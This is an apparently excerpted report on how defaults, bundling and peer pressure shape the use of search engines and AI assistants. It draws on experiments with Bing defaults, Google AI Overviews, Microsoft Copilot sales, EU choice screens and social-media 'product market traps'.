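Nearly all of ChatGPT's users stayed with it in March 2026, although they could have switched to a free rival within minutes. Many probably preferred ChatGPT, but others may have stayed because people tend to keep what they already have. Few people know what they would use if their phone or browser had come with something else, so instead of asking them, researchers can change the default for randomly chosen people and count how many change it back. Much of this work concerns search engines and web browsers, and a newer experiment covers the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results.

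### Three ways a default keeps people

Changing a default takes effort because the user has to find the right setting and know how to change it. A default can also keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs about a rival. Someone who has only used Google may think Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is worse than it is. Inattention favors the default too. Many people never think about which search engine they want, so they would keep the one they have even if they preferred another and could switch with one click.

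Whether a disliked default keeps its users depends on why they haven't switched. People put off by the effort of switching leave when it gets easier, and people with mistaken beliefs about rivals leave after trying one. Inattentive people leave only when something makes them think about the choice, which a backlash might do.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, built all three mechanisms into a model of the choice between Google and Bing. In the model, someone whose browser starts with Google switches to Bing if they are paying attention and if the improvement they expect outweighs the effort. Bing's share among such people is therefore

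(1 − φ) × S(*q* − *c*)

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention, *q* is how much better people believe Bing to be (negative if they think it is worse), and *c* is the effort of switching, spread over the time they expect to benefit. S is the share of attentive people who choose Bing at those values of *q* and *c*. It is rarely zero or one, because tastes differ.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

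In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited American desktop users through Prolific, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 people who searched often enough and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
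|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks, which has no bearing on search | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

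The shares include people who turned the money down.

People in the active-choice group could not overlook the question, and the instructions removed most of the effort of switching. They had no new experience of Bing, so their opinion of it did not change. Bing's share of their searches rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%. The 1.2% who chose to switch were about two people in a group of 149. With numbers that small, the true figure could be 3% or 4%, but that would still make little difference to Google. The researchers estimated the effort of switching to be worth less than half a cent per two weeks of use.

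The paid trial isolates the effect of beliefs about Bing. Its participants also chose with full instructions, but only after using Bing for two weeks, so the gap between 2.5% and 22% must come from that experience. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among people who accepted $10 rose from about −1.4 to −0.9. They still preferred Google on average, but a third of those who had switched for the money kept Bing without it. When the researchers later asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, so some of what looks like learning may be habit.

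Comparing the paid trial with the default change shows the effect of inattention. Both groups had tried Bing, but nobody asked the default-change group to choose again. The 18-point gap between them overstates the effect somewhat, because more people accept $10 to use Bing for two days than for two weeks. Among people who switched, the default-change group still made 46% of its searches on Bing after two months, compared with 35% for the paid-trial group. Asked why they had stayed, 42% of the default-change group said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

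### Why asking people to choose changed so little

The researchers estimate that 34% of users never think about which search engine they use, yet making people think about it barely helped Bing.

Of 100 people whose browser starts with Google, about 34 never consider which search engine to use. Fewer than three in 100 wanted Bing when the researchers asked, so only about one of those 34 was using Google through inattention alone. If the same 100 people had Bing as their default, the 34 inattentive users would all stay with it. The other 66 would get to know Bing and then think about which engine they want, and about 18% of them, or 12 people, would keep it. Bing would end up with 46 of the 100, although only 18 would pick it if all of them knew both engines and thought about the choice.

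The researchers used their model to estimate what various changes would do to the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing:

| Change | Bing's share | Gain or loss for the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome, Google's browser | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice in every browser | 10.9% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows Bing's true quality | 20.3% | +$0.32 |
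| No effort, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 25.9% | +$0.06 |

Removing all three frictions would lower Google's share by 13 points, or about one in seven of its desktop users. Most of Google's lead therefore reflects real preference, and the default accounts for a substantial minority of it. The frictions also interact. Correcting people's beliefs would raise Bing's share by 9 points and making everyone choose would not raise it at all, but doing both would raise it by 13, because some people would switch only if they knew Bing's quality and also stopped to think.

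Making everyone choose a search engine would slightly help Google because Microsoft's browser, Edge, uses Bing by default. In the experiment, 14% of Bing users switched to Google when the researchers asked them to choose. A choice screen hurts whichever product depends more on its default than on people's preferences, which is not always the market leader.

The loss of $73 a year comes from people who strongly prefer Google but never get round to switching back. A default can therefore produce both heavy use and a lot of annoyance.

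For half of the people offered $10 to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the worst links at the top. They rated Bing markedly lower than the others did, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 points. That fall is within the range of chance, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points. At least for search, people can notice that a product has got worse and mostly keep using it.

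These results come from desktop computers, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Google's lawyers and its critics can both cite the results, and the researchers have ties to both sides, since three used to work at Microsoft Research and one has consulted for Google in litigation.

DuckDuckGo (2026), a smaller search engine, argues from its own research in a brief to an American appeals court that Google's defaults are sticky and distort what people choose. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the results from the default-change group support it. Less evidence supports the feedback between use and quality in Hovenkamp's model, in which broad defaults for a dominant engine also discourage rivals from entering and investing. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing access to all of Google's data would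 raise the share of searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work.

*Competition by Design*, a paper by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer hosted by Georgetown University, describes an experiment with 15 conditions, nine of them on iPhones. Some participants run a small program that makes them pick from five search engines. Others get the same list with Google in last place or left out, and for one group the program sets DuckDuckGo as the default. A later phase checks whether people have switched back. Comparing the ordinary list with the one that omits Google would help separate the effect of being given a choice from the effect of being forced to try something new. The paper reports no results.

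### Browser choice screens in Europe

In March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, began to require browser choice screens on phones. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Mozilla's Firefox browser by comparing its daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra growth in the EU came from the screens.

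Firefox use on Apple's iOS was about 12% higher in the first month than it would have been without the mandate, and 113% higher from the fifteenth month onward. The increase averaged 60% over the whole period. On Android the effect also grew with time, and use was 12% higher from the fifteenth month onward.

Apple showed its browser choice screen to everyone who opened Safari, its own browser, on an up-to-date device. It later removed a "Not Now" button that let people put off the decision, and began replacing Safari at the bottom of the home screen with the chosen browser if it was newly downloaded. On Android, the choice screen appeared mainly on new or reset phones, and Chrome usually kept its place on the home screen whatever the user chose.

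Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate the effect on Android users who saw a screen. In a survey, 36% of smartphone owners planned to buy a new phone within a year. If the same share of Android users saw a screen, a 12% rise overall means a rise of about 33% among them. However, Samsung phones make up about half of Android use in the EU, and some are exempt because Chrome isn't their default. If no Samsung phone showed the screen, the rise among those who saw one was about 68%.

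An increase of 113% looks very different from the tiny effect of active choice on Bing, but much of the contrast comes from expressing one as a percentage and the other in points of market share:

| | Without a choice screen | With one | Increase in percent | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, in the active-choice group | 0.7% | 1.9% | 171% | 1.2 |
| An invented browser with 1% of the market | 1% | 2.1% | 113% | 1.1 |
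| An invented browser with 20% of the market | 20% | 42.6% | 113% | 22.6 |

In percentage terms, active choice helped Bing more than the European screens helped Firefox. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily users on phones across the EU. Akesson and colleagues estimate a long-run increase of 26%, or roughly 1.2 million users, across both mobile operating systems. That is a large gain for Mozilla, but it equals about 0.3% of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Their data cover only Firefox, so they cannot tell how many of the new users came from Safari or Chrome rather than from other small browsers. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

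Europe's earlier choice screens for search engines had a similarly modest effect. The researchers who ran the Bing experiment wrote in ProMarket that the screens reduced Google's share by less than two percentage points. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared remedies in Europe, Russia and Turkey and found that all three reduced Google's share of mobile searches, by amounts that depended on their design.

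### AI summaries that nobody asked for

Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, are a stronger default. They appear when Google's systems predict that they would help, without the user opening an assistant or typing anything beyond the usual search.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of removing Google's AI summaries. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. They all installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, a version of Google that answers every search as a chatbot would.

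Google produced a summary, or would have, for about 42% of searches. For those searches the results were:

| | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries therefore cut clicks to other websites by 38%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced a summary, as expected if nothing else about the extension affected their behavior. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. The summaries did not detectably change clicks on advertisements, which are how Google makes money from search.

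People without summaries were just as satisfied. In both groups, people gave Google average ratings of about 4 out of 5 for overall quality of service, the information it gave and the ease of finding things. More than 95% of each group either had not noticed any change to their search pages or were not sure.

The number of searches did not change detectably either. People who saw summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who did not. That difference has a margin of error of roughly 17 searches either way, so the summaries could have raised searching by a fifth or slightly reduced it.

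Participants who were less comfortable with AI tools still relied on the summaries, though about half as much as those who were more comfortable. Removing a summary added about 0.15 clicks per search in the less comfortable group and 0.28 in the more comfortable group. Comfort is not the same as approval, but it is the study's closest measure of it.

A shorter path to the same answer should make people more satisfied, but satisfaction did not differ. The saving may be only a few seconds per search, too little to affect a rating given two weeks later. Some people may also spend the time they save checking whether the summary is right. Agarwal and Sen's draft is preliminary and does not yet report how long people spent on the websites they visited.

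Polls are more favorable to AI summaries. Morning Consult (2025) asked Americans about seven common kinds of search, and large majorities called AI summaries helpful for every one. This is consistent with the experiment, because a summary's private benefit is only how much more it helps than the links beneath it. If the links are nearly as good, people will call the summary helpful when asked but not miss it when it is removed.

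Many more people in the AI Mode group removed the extension, even though removing it before the two weeks were up lost them a bonus payment. Many others installed a second extension that forced Google back to plain links. Those who stayed rated Google between 2.9 and 3.2 on average, but the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left. Google users tolerated a default that left most of the page unchanged, but many went to some trouble to escape one that replaced it.

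### Reading summaries without choosing them

According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of American adults say they read AI summaries in search results, 30% say they do not, and 10% are not sure. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and the true figure is probably higher. Some of these people may be avoiding chatbots on purpose.

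The 60% is a poor measure of demand because it includes anyone who has read even one summary, and avoiding them altogether takes some care. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an earlier survey, found that 65% of adults came across the summaries at least sometimes. Most people who see them apparently read some of them, as they might read anything at the top of a page.

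People also can't easily refuse Google's AI summaries. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls them a core part of search and states that such features "cannot be turned off". Users can apply a filter that leaves only web links, but they have to do so after each search. In October, Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, offered readers two imperfect workarounds. A month later, Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, still complained about the lack of an off switch. In France, where the summaries arrived in July, Linternaute's *AI Overviews* (2026) told readers that they could disable the summaries and advised them to do so, though it may have meant a similar workaround.

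Two recent controls do not remove the summaries from a searcher's page, though both sound like off switches. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) describes an opt-out for website owners. *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (Google, 2026) announces a setting that lets people keep their search history without Google training AI on it.

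Google could also test whether people want the summaries by turning them off for a random group, telling those users, and counting how many turn them back on. If Google instead left the summaries on and offered an off switch, low use of the switch would prove little on its own, because inattentive people would leave the summaries on whatever they thought of them.

### From search engines to AI assistants

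How much of this applies to AI assistants depends on how a person reaches them. Someone who types a few words into the address bar gets the default search engine without thinking about it. Someone who opens the ChatGPT app has already made a choice, so inattention should matter less. It should matter more when the assistant is built into something people already use, such as a phone's search bar or side button, which is one reason Gemini's position on Android phones is valuable.

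Mistaken beliefs probably matter less for the best-known assistants. Google users in the search experiment had made about 98% of their searches on Google, so Bing was nearly new to them. But most of the AI users in Zou's survey had recently used both ChatGPT and Gemini, so they already had the kind of experience that the experiment paid Google users to get with Bing. Claude is more like Bing, because many people know of it but do not use it. A default that introduced people to Claude could win it users who stayed by choice.

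People also use assistants for different tasks than search engines. Two search engines give much the same result for a shop's opening hours, and even reversing Bing's results drove few people away. Differences between assistants are easier to see on long requests. A programmer can ask two assistants to fix the same bug and run both answers, and an office worker can paste the same report into each and compare the summaries. That should make people less likely to stay with a default when another assistant is better. But many requests to assistants are short questions of the kind people used to type into Google. Few people compare two answers to those, so the default should matter more for them than for long requests.

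Switching search engines takes almost no effort, but switching assistants can mean losing past conversations. The first default assistant a person uses could therefore affect which one they use for years, even if they gave it little thought. A choice screen would help more when a person sets up a new phone than after a year of conversations with the preinstalled assistant.

Defaults also have the most influence on people who hardly care. A $1 payment brought Bing's share to 31% for two weeks, while a $25 payment still left a quarter of searches with Google. Estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show a similar division among AI users, between those who are nearly indifferent and those who care a lot. A default can probably add many of the nearly indifferent to an assistant's user count, including people who dislike AI but not enough to look for the setting. Few of them are likely to pay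 for a subscription, so a company that gains users this way may gain much less revenue than its user count suggests.

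## Whether bundling can carry an AI product that people do not prefer

Making an AI product the default can bring a company many users who will never pay for it. Bundling it with other software can also bring in revenue, even from customers who never use the AI. Microsoft is well placed to profit from this because its Microsoft 365 subscription, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, has hundreds of millions of business users. It has added its assistant, Copilot, to that subscription in several ways. If distribution were enough to make an AI product succeed, Copilot should be one of the most popular assistants at work.

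### Why companies bundle

Bundling gives people an AI assistant with the word processor they already pay for, even if they would never buy the assistant separately. The seller can put the assistant's button where people write documents and read email, and can recover the assistant's cost by raising the package's price. A single contract with an employer can cover its whole workforce. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that the accounting firm EY had deployed a package containing Copilot to 400,000 employees and that NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

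Suppose 1,000 people pay $100 a year for office software that is worth $180 to each of them. An AI assistant would be worth another $60 a year to 100 of them and $5 to the other 900. The seller has three options:

| How the company sells the assistant | Who pays for it | Extra revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, for $50 | The 100 keen customers | $5,000 |
| In the package, with a $40 price rise | All 1,000 | $40,000 |
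| In the package, with the old version openly on sale at $100 | The 100 keen customers | $4,000 |

The 900 would never pay $50 for the assistant, but they accept the price rise to $140 because the package is still worth more than that to them. Even people who dislike the assistant would keep paying unless it made the software worth at least $40 a year less to them. The company would earn more from the bundle than from separate sales unless at least a quarter of its customers cancelled. Customers who don't want the assistant also cost little to serve, because an assistant they never open uses almost no computing power. But the company loses most of the gain if customers know they can keep the old version at the old price.

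### Seats, use and preference

A seat is a licence for one person. An employer can buy 1,000 seats even if only 300 employees open the product in a given week and only 100 would choose it over ChatGPT. These numbers measure sales, use and preference respectively, but news reports about Copilot often treat them as interchangeable.

Microsoft's seat count covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses buy on top of their subscription for up to $30 per user per month. It leaves out home subscribers and people who use Copilot Chat, a more limited version that business subscribers get at no extra charge. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported the first official figure, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported the two that followed:

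| 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Share of business subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April | 20 million | about 4% |
| July | 30 million | about 7% |

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave no new seat count in October. Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats by then, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

Most of these customers could already try Copilot Chat, so the January figure shows that free placement did little to sell the full product. It had been on sale for more than two years, but about 29 in 30 business seats still did not have it. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst whom Foley quotes, noted that OpenAI had found about 35 million paying users without an office suite to attract them. He concluded that "Office isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI.

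The number of seats then doubled in six months, which makes that conclusion look premature. Some of the growth came from lower prices, since Foley reports that many customers get discounts of 20% to 40%. Some probably came from E7, a $99-a-month bundle that includes the full Copilot. Microsoft began selling it in the spring, and within two months hundreds of companies had bought millions of seats. At full price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3% of Microsoft's revenue. The discounts make the true figure lower, but few AI products earn as much.

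### Whether employees use the seats

Evidence from outside Microsoft suggests that many seats were idle in early 2026. Landymore's *Microsoft’s AI Efforts Are Faceplanting*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites analysts at Citi who noted that some companies used only about 10% of the seats they had paid for. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* puts weekly use at 20% to 30% of seats, but cites only unnamed "enterprise surveys".

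Microsoft disputed the *Journal*'s account. It cited "strong, sustained momentum" and a more than tenfold rise in usage over a year, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*. In July Microsoft said that user satisfaction had doubled in three quarters and that average weekly engagement was on a par with Outlook and Teams. Millward reports that by October the number of daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year.

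These claims don't contradict the low estimates, because Microsoft published growth rates without the underlying numbers. If the number of seats had stayed the same, a fivefold rise could have taken daily use from 2% of seats to 10%, or from 15% to 75%. Microsoft also didn't define engagement. If it averaged only over people who opened Copilot that week, its claim could be true with 200 people using Copilot as much as Outlook and another 800 seats unused. Use has almost certainly risen a great deal since the Citi note, but nobody outside the company can tell how high it is now.

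### Whether people choose Copilot

The best-known figures on preference come from Recon Analytics, a market research firm that surveys American adults every week. In its surveys, the share of people whose main tool was Copilot fell from 18.8% to 11.5% between July 2025 and January 2026, while Gemini's share rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. Accounts differ on whom these percentages describe. Landymore says they cover people who pay for Copilot, which would mean that almost nine in ten Copilot subscribers preferred something else. The personal finance site Moneywise says they cover Americans who pay for any AI tool, which would make 11.5% Copilot's share of the whole paid market.

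The second reading fits Recon Analytics' other results better. Recon found that 87% of people who pay for AI pay for their main tool, which would be surprising if nearly all of Copilot's subscribers preferred a rival. On this reading, the fall in Copilot's share is also less damning. The share would have dropped just as far if the number of people who preferred Copilot had stayed the same while the number of paying AI users grew by 63%.

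Moneywise also gives figures that better separate preference from access. Among workers who have only Copilot, 68% use it. Among those who also have ChatGPT, 18% choose Copilot, and among those who have Gemini as well, 8% do. Much of Copilot's use at work therefore seems to depend on the lack of another approved tool. Adding a rival could have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, since some companies may have bought ChatGPT because their staff already preferred it. The 8% applies only to people with all three assistants, so it does not support Moneywise's conclusion that nine out of ten of Microsoft's 450 million business users choose competitors.

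Consumer surveys show a similar weakness. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) found that 57% of American AI users knew of Copilot and 21% actively used it. So about 36% of those who knew of Copilot used it, compared with about 57% for ChatGPT and Gemini. Awareness had risen by four points since January while use stayed flat. Bundling lowers this conversion rate, because everyone who notices the button in Word counts as aware, even if they don't need an assistant. In Zou's survey, Copilot's rate was about the same as Claude's.

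Which users Copilot is losing may matter more than its average use. Between January and May, its active use fell from 37% to 22% among AI users with postgraduate degrees and from 33% to 29% among those earning over $100,000, the two groups most likely to pay for a subscription. It rose among those without degrees and those earning under $50,000. Morning Consult published no sample sizes for these groups, so the 15-point fall may be partly chance. But Claude gained eight or nine points in both the postgraduate and high-income groups.

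Some of Copilot's trouble comes from poor quality. The Information's *Microsoft’s Nadella Pressures Deputies to Accelerate Copilot Improvements* describes an email in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that the tools connecting Copilot to Gmail and Outlook mostly "don't really work". Timing also hurt Copilot. Microsoft's salespeople had counted on the company's long relationships with IT departments, but many office workers had already tried ChatGPT at home, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*.

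Landymore notes that Copilot's customers objected to having it forced on them, but that is dislike of how one company sells one product. A worker who ignores Copilot and opens ChatGPT is still using AI.

Bundling can also create preference, as paying people to try an unfamiliar search engine did in the Bing experiment. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* found that exposure at work raised adoption of Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity much more than it raised adoption of ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that people who use Copilot at work are most likely to use it at home too when they already use Microsoft products, and calls this "the signature of distribution, not preference". It could be both, since some people who first used Copilot through their employer may have come to like it.

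### Meta AI and Gemini

Meta and Google have also added assistants to products with large audiences, with very different results. Meta AI appears inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which have billions of users. But in a late 2025 survey (S&P Global, 2025), only 25% of Americans who used generative AI had used Meta AI, compared with 40% for Gemini and 73% for ChatGPT. In Zou's survey, about 3% of Meta AI's recent users made it their main tool, compared with about a third of Gemini's. Meta also barred rival assistants from WhatsApp, but was later ordered in Europe to readmit them.

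Recon Analytics followed where people go when they change their main tool. Between June and September 2026, 5,751 people named both the assistant they had left and the one they had moved to:

| Assistant | Became someone's main tool | Stopped being someone's main tool | Gained for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 633 | 376 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 2,325 | 1,871 | 1.2 |
| Gemini | 1,400 | 1,251 | 1.1 |
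| Copilot | 388 | 496 | 0.8 |
| Alexa+ (Amazon) | 253 | 463 | 0.5 |
| Meta AI | 150 | 316 | 0.5 |

Copilot, Alexa+ and Meta AI all come with something people already own or use, yet each lost more people who used it as their main assistant than it gained. Those people may still use them, since about 90% of switchers kept their old assistant as a second or third tool. Bundling evidently helps keep an assistant in occasional use, which is enough to keep its monthly user count high. But the survey excludes enterprise contracts, so it would miss much of Copilot's growth inside large companies.

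Gemini is the exception. On Android phones it has been replacing Google Assistant, the older voice assistant that people opened by holding down a button or swiping from a corner of the screen. Android Authority's *Android may soon recommend you use an 'optimized' voice assistant* (2025) explains that users can pick another assistant in the phone's settings, but that Samsung labels Google's as recommended. Gemini's position may also suit an assistant better than Meta AI's, because people who hold down that button or type in a search bar already have a question, whereas people usually open WhatsApp to talk to a friend.

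Google improved Gemini while promoting it, so its growth over that period could have come from the improvements or the promotion. Similarweb's traffic data are some evidence that the improvements helped. Gemini's share of visits to AI websites more than doubled in the seven months to January 2026, and those visits don't include people opening Gemini with a phone button. Placement could still explain the growth, because the phone could have introduced people to Gemini and Google can promote it in search and in Chrome.

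The reasons people give also point to both causes. When Recon Analytics asked new Gemini users to rank their reasons for switching, 19% put better answers first, compared with 17% of new ChatGPT users. Only 119 of the new Gemini users, about 9%, wrote a reason in their own words, and about a quarter of those mentioned Google search, Chrome, Android or their phone. That is only about 30 people, but the share probably understates the effect of placement, because few people would notice that a default had influenced them.

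Google could use its own records to separate the effect of placement from that of quality. If some phones received the new button months before others, the difference in Gemini use between their owners would show the effect of placement, since both groups would have had the same model. How iPhone owners responded to a new model would show more of the effect of quality. The two effects would still partly overlap, because an assistant is more useful when it can read a person's files and email. The manager who compared Copilot with Gemini in Nadella's email thread had noticed that Gemini was getting better at working with Google Drive. An independent company can offer a similar connection, but it needs the user's permission and access to the other company's product.

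### Copilot and the price of Microsoft 365 in Australia

In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Australian home subscriptions and raised their prices. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law as well as competition law, sued the company over how it had told customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, these were the annual prices:

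| Plan | Before | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |

Existing customers could keep their old features and price, without Copilot, by switching to a "Classic" plan. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately left this plan out of two emails and a blog post, giving customers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. Customers could find the Classic plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC argues that the emails and blog post were false or misleading under the Australian Consumer Law and affected about 2.7 million people.

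Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says* reports that Microsoft initially said it was reviewing the claim and that consumer trust and transparency were "top priorities". The ACCC wants penalties, redress for customers and orders against the company. No judgment appears to have been issued by early December 2026, so the claim that Microsoft hid the plan remains an allegation.

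If all 2.7 million customers renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would collect between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. The true figure must be lower, because some customers cancelled or switched to the Classic plan. The ACCC believes that many more would have chosen Classic had they known about it, though nobody has measured how many. If the ACCC is right, part of the extra revenue came from people who would otherwise have avoided the price rise and who may never have opened Copilot. Microsoft's worldwide figures are consistent with this. Its revenue from home subscriptions rose 24% in the quarter to June 2026, which Microsoft attributed to higher revenue per user.

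Few customers could avoid Copilot by cancelling, because they would have lost Word and Excel too. They complained instead, and told each other on Reddit and elsewhere how to get the Classic plan. The ACCC says those reports helped it discover the alleged conduct. If the ACCC wins, the law allows a penalty of up to three times the benefit Microsoft gained, so the complaints could cost Microsoft more than it earned from the price rise in Australia.

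In July 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation into whether Microsoft had misled home subscribers. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Personal plan cost £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, and that Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out. The authority has not found that Microsoft broke the law.

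### What bundling buys

Bundling gets people to try a product, and it can earn money before they like it. Its main benefit to Microsoft may have been time to improve Copilot. A start-up might have run out of money if its main product had reached 3.3% of potential customers after two years and many of them weren't using it. Microsoft made more than $155 billion in operating income in the year to June 2026, so it could keep working on Copilot. Holmes and Woo report in *Microsoft Memo Details AI App Overhaul to ‘Earn the Right to Exist’* that an executive told staff the company would merge its home and business apps and remove features that customers did not want. The quoted phrase suggests that Microsoft's managers did not think distribution was enough.

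Even with bundling, few people turn first to Copilot, Meta AI or Alexa+. That limits what these products can earn from individuals, who mostly pay for their main tool. Employers can keep paying for an assistant their staff don't prefer, and Recon Analytics found that an employer or team covered the cost for 65% of the paying users who had switched to Copilot. But employers can see how many seats go unused and buy fewer when the contract ends. Renewals will therefore be a better guide to Copilot's future than first sales, especially for customers who bought at a discount.

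Microsoft now also charges for some of Copilot's more demanding work by the amount of AI that customers consume. Millward reports that the number of customers paying this way grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. From December 1, Microsoft planned to turn on this billing by default for smaller businesses, with a spending limit that could be set to zero. Microsoft still collects the subscription fee for an unused seat but earns no usage fees from it, so its income from Copilot will depend more than before on whether employees want to use the product.

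## Pressure to use AI from peers, schools and employers

An office worker who writes reports without Copilot may start to look slow once colleagues use it to write theirs in half the time.

The extreme case is the product market trap mentioned earlier. Each resident's use of AI in the town example harmed all the others equally, but in a trap, other people's use does the most harm to those who abstain. This pushes them to use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

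Suppose all of a student's friends are on TikTok. Compared with a world without TikTok, using it leaves the student $10 a month worse off, and staying away leaves them $40 worse off. The student would want $30 to quit alone but would pay $10 to have everyone quit. Let *u* be the value of using a product and *v* the value of abstaining, both measured against a world without it. The payment a user wants for quitting alone is *u* − *v*. The user is trapped if *u* − *v* is positive and *u* is negative. A count of users doesn't distinguish this student from someone who loves TikTok.

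### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured both amounts for TikTok and Instagram among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). A 2024 draft of the paper describes the procedure in detail. The researchers first offered users various sums, up to $200, to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then repeated the offers, telling users that all other participants at their university would also get offers to quit. Finally, they asked users whether they wanted all participants at their university, themselves included, to deactivate together, and added money to whichever option each user had turned down.

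| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others also had offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

In the notation above, *u* − *v* is $55 for the average TikTok user and *u* is −$24, so *v* is −$79. These users wanted to be paid $55 to leave because being left out would be even worse than staying.

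The same procedure gave map apps a clearly positive value, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them, so hostility to phones or technology companies does not easily explain the result. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fear of missing out was the main reason 76% of Instagram users who wished the platform did not exist stayed on it. The figure for such TikTok users was 40%.

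The dollar figures are rough. The researchers said they would carry out the joint deactivation at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but none reached that share. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who declined were less likely to want the platform gone than those who took part. When the researchers asked participants directly, with no money involved, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. Instagram is the bigger trap by that measure, but TikTok is the bigger one by the dollar figures.

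The estimates of how much Americans would accept to give up AI tools match only the first row of the table, so they can't show whether AI is a trap.

### Parents who fear their children will fall behind

The nearest equivalent for AI is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026). In its two main experiments, 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada said how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork.

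One parent in 100 had a chance to receive the subscription. A computer drew a random sum of money for each of them. Parents who had named a higher figure got the subscription, and the others got the money. Exaggerating could leave a parent with a subscription when they would have preferred the cash, so the best strategy was to answer honestly. According to an earlier working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), the winners actually received $60 and instructions for subscribing, because there was no way to give Claude Pro as a gift.

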